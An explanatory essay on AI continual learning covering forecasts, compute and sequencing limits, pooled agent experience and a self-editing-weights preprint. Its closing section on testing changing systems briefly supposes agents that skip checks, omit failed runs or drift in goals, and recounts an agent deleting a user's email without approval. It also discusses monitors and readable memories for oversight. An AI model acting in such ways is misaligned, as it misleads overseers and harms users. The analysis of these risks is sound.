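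How much of this happens depends on how continual learning improves. Agents may get only longer context windows and better notes, learning methods may advance in steps over several years, or one method may suddenly work well.

### Longer context and better notes

Some people think agents can accomplish a lot with fixed weights. Transformer quotes Mowshowitz's view that models stuck at about their current level without continual learning would still have "a transformational impact". In February 2026 he predicted that context and skills (written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them) would mostly solve the problem, and that this would be clear within the year.

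The policy writer Dean Ball changed his mind in the same month after using new coding agents. He found that Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his older projects before starting a new one. It might find, for example, that a dataset had caused trouble two months earlier because it needed an unusual preparation step. Ball said a software engineer learns this kind of thing over weeks or months on the job.

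The same ability can also make replies worse. Pathways AI calls current methods "janky" and says Claude's memory system routinely leads the model to mention something irrelevant at the end of a reply. In both cases, the result depends on whether the model can tell which old record matters now.

If agents got much better at continual learning, they could take over research tasks with a written history and a way to check the result. They could reproduce papers, move training code to new hardware, repeat old experiments on new data and do most routine troubleshooting. An agent working on the diverging run would find March's failed restart and stop suspecting the learning rate. It would still need a person to supply whatever nobody had recorded and to decide whether the design was worth fixing.

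In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel repeated his view that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if all they can carry from one session to the next is notes in text files.

### Improvement by steps

Patel also expects continual learning to improve gradually rather than through a single breakthrough. In his December 2025 essay, he compares it with in-context learning, which researchers are still improving years after GPT-3. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, but he thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

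*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also starts with small steps but moves through them much faster. Its fictional leading company updates its model more and more often, and by early 2027 the weights change daily. Later that year, automated research helps the company find a more efficient method.

If continual learning improved gradually, agents would probably take over tasks in order of how quickly the results arrive. In its first month, an agent whose weights changed every week could learn from hundreds of bug fixes and dozens of small experiments, but it would see the results of only three or four large training runs in a laboratory that makes forty a year. It might soon run a series of small experiments for several weeks without help, while people still decided which large runs to pay for.

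How quickly these steps happen depends on how much AI helps produce them. Companies hope to build an AI researcher first and have a million copies of it work out how to learn from experience. Patel finds this "super implausible", because the automated researcher would lack a basic ability that children have. A commenter on his essay replies that the agents don't need this ability as long as they speed up ordinary research. The commenter suggests that if continual learning is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, good enough agents might shorten that to 1 to 3 years.

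The reply makes sense, since people invent plenty of things that do what people can't. But 15 years becomes 3 only if research goes five times as fast. METR estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times for Anthropic. At that rate, 5 years would become 2.6, and 15 would become nearly 8.

### If one method suddenly works

The remaining possibility is a method that lets a model learn from months of work about as well as a person does, without losing its earlier abilities. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents such a method as closer than most people assume. An agent could then stay with a project, build the kind of judgment that Patel's editors developed, and choose most of its own experiments. A laboratory could copy that agent whenever it needed another experienced researcher.

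The computing such a method requires would determine how quickly it mattered. In a comment on Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Greenblatt puts the computing in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. Dividing one by the other gives

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes.

If AI could learn as much from each experience as the best people do, with the same amount of computing, one training budget would cover thousands of lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt thinks this would produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. He therefore expects that, for a while, AI will either keep learning less from each experience than people do or need more computing to match them. A method that needed much more computing would spread slowly even if it worked.

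A preprint from November 2026 sounds like a sudden advance of this kind. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, along with some graded answers to mathematics problems and a programming workspace without training tools. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model's best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on problems it hadn't seen.

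But every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. In the eight sessions reported for the main procedure, the model withdrew its edit five times, and one of the three edits it submitted made no significant difference. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. The result is evidence that a model can improve itself without ordinary training, but a research agent needs to retain what it learns and build on it across sessions.

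A sudden success in continual learning might also give one company a large lead, because the agents with the most customers would learn the most. Patel doubts the lead would last, because using a new feature tends to reveal roughly how it works, and rivals have so far caught up within months. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests rivals might no longer catch up so quickly once AI matches the median human researcher at improving algorithms.

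### Limits that better memory leaves in place

Better continual learning would do little about a shortage of computing power. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 40 large training runs a year, and 10 of them repeat something that earlier runs had settled. Perfect memory would free those 10 for new questions, raising the number of informative runs from 30 to 40. Good judgment could get more out of each run, but the laboratory would still be limited to 40 runs a year.

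Some experiments also have to wait for others. Eight training runs of three weeks each take 24 weeks if each run depends on the result of the one before. If people need two weeks between runs to interpret the results and prepare the next run, the project takes 38 weeks. An agent that did that work in an hour would cut the total to just over 24 weeks, but learning faster couldn't cut it below 24.

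Unclear measures of success may be the hardest limit to remove. If a group needs a year to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, an agent has one example to learn from after that year. Quick learning can make things worse when the measure is wrong, as with the score that favoured learning rates close to zero.

Taking these limits together with how quickly each kind of task gives feedback, the three courses might divide the work as follows:

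| Course | Tasks that could pass to agents | Tasks that would stay with people |
|---|---|---|
| Context and notes | Reproducing results, moving code, routine troubleshooting | Supplying unrecorded context, choosing questions, judging unclear results |
| Progress by steps | Also series of small experiments lasting weeks | Choosing aims, approving large runs, checking what agents have learned |
| Sudden success | Most of a project, including the choice of experiments | Setting overall aims, dividing up computing power, overseeing the agents |

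### Pooling the experience of thousands of agents

People share what they learn slowly, by talking, writing and training one another. Patel thinks a key advantage of advanced AI will be that copies of a model can share what they have learned. In December 2025 he relayed a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents could do different jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model, which would learn from all of them in batches.

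Suppose a laboratory runs 30,000 agents for one hour, and everything one agent learns is shared with all the others. Together they gather 30,000 hours of experience, or 15 working years at 2,000 hours a year. This is an upper limit, because many of the agents will learn the same things.

Patel expects the first thousand agents in a job such as consulting to learn a great deal, and the next thousand less. He suspects that the benefit follows a power law in the number of agents. As an illustration, let

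distinct hours of experience = *N*ᵃ,

where *N* is the number of agents, each working for one hour, and *a* measures how much their experiences differ. If *a* is 1, nothing overlaps and the answer is 30,000 hours. If *a* is 0.8, it is about 3,800 hours, or just under two years. If *a* is 0.5, it is 173 hours, or about a month. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, and the agents in ResearchGym that kept proposing one basic recipe suggest that it could be low.

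Pooling helps most with rare events. Suppose a fault in one type of machine shows up once in every 10,000 hours of work. One person would see it about once in five years, but 30,000 agents would see it about three times an hour, and the other agents would then know what to look for.

Mistakes spread just as easily. If 2 percent of the agents record a false lesson, 600 false lessons reach every agent. Agreement between agents isn't a reliable check, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. If a thousand of them blame the learning rate, that may be little stronger evidence than if one does. The laboratory would have to test important lessons before sharing them, which also takes computing power.

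Many useful lessons also take more than an hour to learn. Over 15 years, a researcher could run about 260 three-week experiments one after another and use each result to plan the next. After an hour, the 30,000 agents wouldn't have finished one. They could start many at the same time, but if each experiment used a thousand chips, 30,000 experiments would need 30 million chips, and none could benefit from the results of the others.

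Suppose that *a* is 0.8, a tenth of the lessons are wrong, and half of the rest have to wait for unfinished experiments. That leaves about 1,700 hours of experience, or ten months instead of 15 years. Gaining ten months of experience in an hour would still be an enormous advantage over a single researcher.

The commenter who defends automated research makes a similar argument for present training methods. An AI collective might need a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but with 30,000 copies collecting it, the collective could still learn thirty times as fast. The commenter allows an exception for skills such as winning a war, because the copies can't gather experience from a thousand separate wars. Deciding how to spend a year's computing budget is a milder case of the same problem.

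### How the forecasts have fared

In June 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor. In a comment, Kokotajlo gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2028, because he expected automated coding to speed up research.

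People at Anthropic have sounded more confident. Transformer reports that in the summer of 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Position in late November 2026 |
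|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032 | Too early to judge |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Too early to judge |
| Amodei, summer 2025 | Easier than it looks | Some support from learning in context |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade to fix this and other weaknesses | Too early to judge |
| Douglas, December 2025 | Solved satisfactorily in 2026 | Unlikely on most readings |
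| Patel, December 2025 | An early version in 2026, then 5 to 10 more years | Research methods exist, and products still rely on notes |
| Mowshowitz, February 2026 | Skills and context clearly good enough within the year | Better agents, but no agreement |

Douglas didn't define "satisfying", so his prediction is hard to score. Models have become much better at learning within a session, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest, and agents now work for days using notes. But the best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, and leading models still have fixed weights. Google's method for moving recent information into the weights is a sign of progress, though Search Engine Journal describes it as published research that may or may not reach products.

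Events are also moving more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. To stay on the scenario's schedule, the daily-updated model it places in early 2027 would have to appear within a few months. Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to 2028 by the time he replied to Patel. The commenter on the December essay still expected events to roughly follow the scenario, but more slowly.

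Subramani and colleagues also surveyed a small group of AI safety researchers, nine of whom let them publish their answers. Five of the seven who answered the relevant question put the chance of widespread continual learners within three years below 50 percent, and three of those five put it below 30. The answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points. One respondent who said 40 percent would have said 65 if working prototypes had counted, even ones with problems of cost, reliability or security. Another expected a wait of 10 to 15 years.

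Four of six respondents still thought the first transformative AI would more likely than not be a continual learner. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that could do the work of most full-time jobs, or work that earns over half of the world's wages. Subramani and colleagues call the survey low-effort and say a better one would include more established experts. Two comments also objected that the definition of continual learning seemed to require changes to the weights, so some respondents may have forecast something narrower than others did.

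### Testing a system that keeps changing

Companies test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing it. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer. In August 2026, Patel argued that the boundary between training and use will disappear, so locking in safety rules now would be a mistake. The same premise could equally support rules that require testing after release.

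Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose testing of that kind. They describe a system's response *y* to a request *x* as a draw from

*p*(*y* | *z*, *x*),

where *z* is the system's internal state, including its context, memories and weights. In a frozen system, *z* is the same for every user on every day, so a test before release describes all later use. In a system that learns, each exchange changes *z*, and two copies with different users drift apart. Pacchiardi and colleagues count learning in the context window and in stored notes as well as in the weights, so the problem already exists on a small scale.

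A change in one habit can affect others. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. Other changes matter more. A coding agent that helps a security researcher for months might become skilled at breaking into systems without anyone intending it. A research agent that gets credit for every finished experiment might gradually stop running checks that delay the result.

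An agent's goals could also shift. Suppose an agent has instructions to follow its user's wishes and to report results honestly, and the user asks it to leave out a failed run. The agent has to decide which instruction matters more. If it saves that decision and applies it more widely next time, its goals may slowly move away from what its developers tested. In the survey, eight of nine respondents expected continual learners based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected such reflection to cause significant drift in early transformative systems. The risk is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it yet.

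To catch such changes, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting a learning system through long stretches of simulated work before release. Evaluators would pause its learning at regular intervals to test what it can do and how it tends to behave. They could then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy's abilities and behavior will change. If the predictions became unreliable, the developer could pause the system's learning or return it to an earlier state.

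Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles. Small differences in experience may grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in weather forecasting. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and evaluators who see only a harmless one can't rule out others. Simulation would be especially difficult for research agents, because evaluators can't cheaply produce the results of six months of large experiments. They could replay the records of finished projects, but a new agent might try an experiment that nobody had run.

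The method of continual learning affects how well people can supervise it. If agents store lessons as text, a researcher can read, correct or delete them. Subramani and colleagues want to keep as much of the learning as possible in this form. They think early adoption would help, because companies would build tools around readable memories and then be reluctant to give them up.

Even if the memories were readable, people would still have to read them. If 30,000 agents each wrote one lesson an hour, a person who spent a minute on each would need 500 hours to read an hour's output. People would have to read samples and use other AI systems to screen the rest. A lesson that looks harmless alone may also have bad effects when combined with others.

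Better memory could make some agents safer. If compaction did remove Summer Yue's instruction not to act without her approval, an agent that reliably retained instructions would not have kept deleting her email.
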